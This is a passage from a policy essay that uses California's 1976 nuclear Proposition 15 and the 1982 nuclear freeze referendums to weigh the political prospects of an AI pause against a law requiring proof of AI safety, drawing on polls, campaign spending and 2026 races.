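The supporters' own evidence strengthened this reply. They told voters that emergency safety systems had failed all six tests on scale models, and that the industry had failed for 30 years to solve the waste problem. Those failures are good reasons to demand proof, but also to think that none is coming. Campaigners for a proof-first AI law would have the same difficulty. If they say that nobody knows how to control superhuman AI, opponents can quote them to show that the law is a ban.

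Supporters also did not control the words on the ballot. The California attorney general's office writes the titles of initiatives, and it began this one by stating that the measure "prohibits nuclear power plant construction" after one year unless certain conditions are met. A pollster can ask whether companies should wait until they can show that AI is safe, but voters might well see the word "prohibits" in the ballot title of a measure that required this.

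### Why Californians voted no

About 1.95 million people voted for Proposition 15 and 4.05 million against. Many observers had expected a close race until April, when the state's supreme court struck down limits on campaign spending. After that, they expected the proposition to lose by about 60% to 40%. Meyers (1988) found in *A Study of California Initiatives 1976-1986* that opponents outspent supporters by about three to one.

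The federal government also helped the opponents. Its energy research agency shipped nearly 80,000 pro-nuclear pamphlets to California that April, according to Environmental Law Reporter. *Federal Attempts to Influence the Outcome* (1978), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, concluded that senior officials had set out to present nuclear power favourably and avoid discussing its drawbacks, but had broken no law.

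Even so, Meyers doubts that more equal spending would have changed the result. Across 34 California initiatives, he found little or no relationship between spending and share of the vote. But all six initiatives whose opponents spent at least $6 million (in 1986 dollars) lost, while 11 of the 13 whose opponents spent less than $500,000 passed. These figures don't prove that spending defeats initiatives, since opponents may spend less when they expect to lose. They are still a reason not to dismiss the possibility, particularly as Chevron and other business interests paid for the study.

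A better explanation is that most Californians liked nuclear power. RAND's report on the vote, *Evaluating nuclear power*, found that two-thirds of the public supported continued nuclear development and voted accordingly. There may therefore never have been a majority for requiring proof of safety that the campaign could destroy. With AI, by contrast, most people already want development to slow down.

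The project interviewed more than 1,000 adults in two rounds. The executive summary of Hensler and Hensler (1979) reports that most people knew very little about nuclear plants, and that their knowledge was almost unrelated to whether they favoured the plants. Opponents mainly thought nuclear power was risky, and the belief most closely tied to their opposition was that waste would harm future generations. So people seem to have voted on nuclear power as a whole more than on the standard of proof. If a vote on superhuman AI worked the same way, people would mostly be voting on AI and the companies that make it, which would reduce any difference between the two framings.

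It's less clear whether such a vote would follow party lines. Hensler and Hensler found no evidence that opposition to nuclear power belonged to a wider ideology. Meyers looked at county results and found that conservative counties were much more likely to reject Proposition 15 (a correlation of −0.77, where −1 would be a perfect match). I put more weight on Hensler and Hensler's interviews, because counties differ in many ways besides ideology, and Meyers warns against drawing conclusions about individuals from area totals.

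### Narrower rules that passed

Six days before the vote, California's legislature passed three nuclear bills of its own. One barred new plants until the federal government had identified a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level waste and state legislators had reviewed the finding. Another set a similar condition for reprocessing used fuel, and the third ordered a study of building reactors underground. The bills exempted existing plants and those already well under construction.

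Environmental Law Reporter suggested that the bills may have persuaded many undecided voters that the harsher initiative was premature. If so, the bills drew support away from the stricter measure, as the safeguards option did in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, where it cut support for a ban by two-thirds. Voters can only choose yes or no on a ballot measure, but legislators can offer a middle option before election day.

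The middle option was itself a proof-first rule. Nobody could yet meet its conditions, and the journal noted that it could conceivably halt nuclear expansion in California, as some supporters of the initiative wanted. So the legislature had accepted much the same restriction on new plants that voters rejected a few days later, but its version didn't threaten to close existing ones.

Oregon voters rejected a nearly identical initiative that November, even though it exempted existing plants. In 1980 they approved a narrower measure that barred new nuclear plants until there was a federally licensed permanent site for their waste, and required a statewide vote on each plant. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania happened between the two votes, in 1979, and may have mattered more than the wording. Support for either AI policy could likewise depend more on what AI systems do before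 a vote than on what campaigners call the policy.

### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In 1982, 30% of American voters could vote on the proposal, in ten states and 37 cities and counties, according to Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*. The November measures won by an average of 60% to 40%, according to *Nuclear freeze referendum OK'd in eight states* (Jagoda, 1982).

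Blunt wording doesn't seem to have reduced support much. Among the states with published figures here, Wisconsin had the highest support, with 76% for a "mutual nuclear weapons moratorium and reduction" (Ballotpedia's *Wisconsin International Nuclear Weapons Reduction Negotiations Advisory Question (September 1982)*). Rhode Island's question, which called for an "immediate" freeze, got 59% (Ballotpedia's *Rhode Island Freeze on Production and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons, Proposal 10*). New Jersey's got 66%, but it also proposed spending the savings on tax cuts and services (Ballotpedia's *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)*), so some people may have voted for it because of that.

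President Reagan argued that a nuclear freeze would lock the United States into an inferior position. Of the nine states that voted on the freeze in November, only Arizona seemed to agree with him, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A strong vote for nuclear freeze*. His argument resembles the claim that an AI pause would let China get ahead. Supporters of the freeze could answer that both countries would have to stop and each could check on the other. AI polls that leave out what other countries would do may therefore understate support for a mutual pause.

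California voted on both kinds of measure, which allows a comparison within one state. The spending figures, from Meyers, are in 1986 dollars.

| | Proposition 15 (1976) | Nuclear freeze (1982) |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Proof of safety first | Openly named halt |
| Effect if it passed | Plants close unless the legislature confirms they are safe | The governor writes to the president |
| Spending by supporters | $2.3 million | $4.0 million |
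| Spending by opponents | $7.3 million | $7,000 |
| Voted yes | 33% | 52% |

The freeze's supporters outspent its opponents by more than 500 to one but won by less than 5 percentage points. Meyers writes that, of 15 successful initiatives, the freeze was the only one where one could argue that spending "bought" the result. The vote is therefore weak evidence of how a measure explicitly described as a halt would do against well-funded opponents.

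The comparison also can't show that "freeze" is a more popular word than "prove", because the stakes differed too much. Proposition 15 threatened three plants that supplied about 5% of California's electricity, four reactors under construction, and related jobs. *California's Proposition 15*, an article in an electricity trade journal, says that the winning campaign stressed the costs and job losses of closing plants, and that voters apparently found the measure too drastic. The freeze votes were largely advisory and cost voters nothing directly. Even Arizona's measure, the one that failed, would only have required the governor to write a letter and declared a "Peace Sunday" (Ballotpedia's *Arizona Proposition 201, Peace Sunday and Nuclear Weapons Freeze Initiative (1982)*).

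The votes show that opponents can attack a measure as a ban even if it includes a proof condition, and that a measure that openly asks for a halt can still pass. A law on superhuman AI would fall somewhere between these two kinds of measure. It would be binding, unlike the freeze, but it wouldn't have to take away any product that people already use.

### Which policy to ask for

People who want stricter limits on AI disagree about which policy to campaign for. In 2024, someone argued on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many of them write, that a pause is good policy but bad politics. A researcher from Rethink Priorities agreed that regulation might be easier to advocate, but said the difference in public support, 19 points in the organisation's 2023 survey, was "perhaps not so big as one might imagine". The researcher expected the difference to depend on the details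 of each policy and how campaigners presented it.

I think the reply is right, and Proposition 15 suggests the gap could shrink further in a campaign. If opponents convince voters that no company can pass the test, a strict proof-first law loses much of its advantage over a pause.

A proof-first law also gives opponents more to attack than a pause does. Meyers found that unsuccessful initiatives were usually complicated, which let opponents concentrate on one or two unpopular features. A proof-first law needs a definition of the systems it covers, a standard of proof and someone to judge whether it has been met, while a pause with an end date needs only the definition and the date. But a company that says its AI is safe will find it awkward to explain why it shouldn't have to show this, a difficulty it doesn't face in opposing a pause.

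Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that in June 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring a federal body to evaluate the most capable models, but not letting it "approve or block deployments". OpenAI might therefore do little to oppose testing rules, which get some of the highest support in polls. It would be much more opposed to a rule that made it wait for approval. Anthropic, however, said the same week that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI.

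A large early lead would help either policy. *Who Changes Their Minds?*, a study of California polls, discusses one version of the campaign wisdom that a proposition ahead by 52% to 43% is much safer than one ahead by 49% to 40%. Both lead by 9 points, but the first can win without any undecided voters. By that rule, the Sanders-Casar proposal, at 68%, and waiting for proof of control, at 82%, both start well. But the people polled had not heard a hostile campaign, and the polls on California's SB 1047 suggest how far support could fall once opponents describe a law in their own words.

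### How much voters care

A majority has little effect on elections if few people base their vote on the issue. In January 2024, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,021 voters to choose between a candidate who supported regulating AI because of its risks and one who preferred a hands-off policy because of its economic benefits. Its *New Poll* reports that 76% chose the pro-regulation candidate and 24% chose the other.

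The question gave each candidate a reason, which makes it fairer than many. But the candidates differed only on AI, while real candidates also differ on issues such as taxes and abortion, so the 76% doesn't show how many people would change their vote because of AI. The institute acknowledged in the same release that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics". It also found that 73% expected AI to matter more to them as the technology developed. People are poor at predicting what will matter to them later, though events since then have given them many reasons to care about AI.

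Support is less dependable when interest is low, because people who have thought little about an issue are more likely to follow their party or the last advertisement they saw. In that poll, 36% weren't sure whether they trusted Joe Biden or Donald Trump more on AI, so many people had not yet sided with either party on the issue. Most proof-first polls have found fairly even support across parties, but a campaign could change that by prompting people to take their party's side.

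### The 2026 elections

Several candidates in 2026 have made AI policy a major part of their politics. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, came first in his primary for a San Francisco seat in the House and faces Connie Chan in the runoff. Alex Bores, then a candidate for Congress in New York, co-sponsored a bill for a one-year moratorium on data centres, and the state legislature passed it. Mallory McMorrow ran for the Senate with what Transformer called an unusually detailed AI agenda. A win for any of them would be weak evidence of support for a halt or a proof requirement, because people choose a candidate for many reasons and San Francisco is not typical of the country.

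Campaign spending is no better a guide. Leading the Future, a political group that wants faster AI development, and Public First, which favours safety rules and has Anthropic's backing, both planned to spend money on the same Republican congressman in Oklahoma. But with these groups involved, a campaign over either policy would have well-funded people on both sides, unlike the freeze in California. It could also be dirty, since Leading the Future's sister organisation admitted to running fake accounts, including one that posed as an anti-AI activist and posted violent rhetoric. The organisation called the accounts parodies run by an outside vendor.

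Opponents of AI restrictions have also revived the jobs argument of 1976. Only 26% of Americans supported building AI data centres, the lowest share among 15 large economies, yet labour unions helped defeat bills to restrict the centres in Illinois, Colorado, Maine and Pennsylvania. Public dislike of a technology doesn't guarantee a law against it when an organised group expects to lose work under that law. Unions might divide differently over a halt on superhuman AI, since their members could lose jobs to the technology itself.

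A state ballot measure on superhuman AI would be a much better test than any of these races, but federal law might prevent it from taking effect. Proposition 15 had the same problem. One study concluded that the measure would barely survive a challenge under federal nuclear law, while another, which the nuclear industry supported, concluded that such state bans were clearly invalid. A draft AI bill in Congress would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not laws on their deployment. Transformer doubted that the bill would pass. If it did, a state could probably still require proof of safety before release, but the state could not pause development or require proof before a company builds a system.
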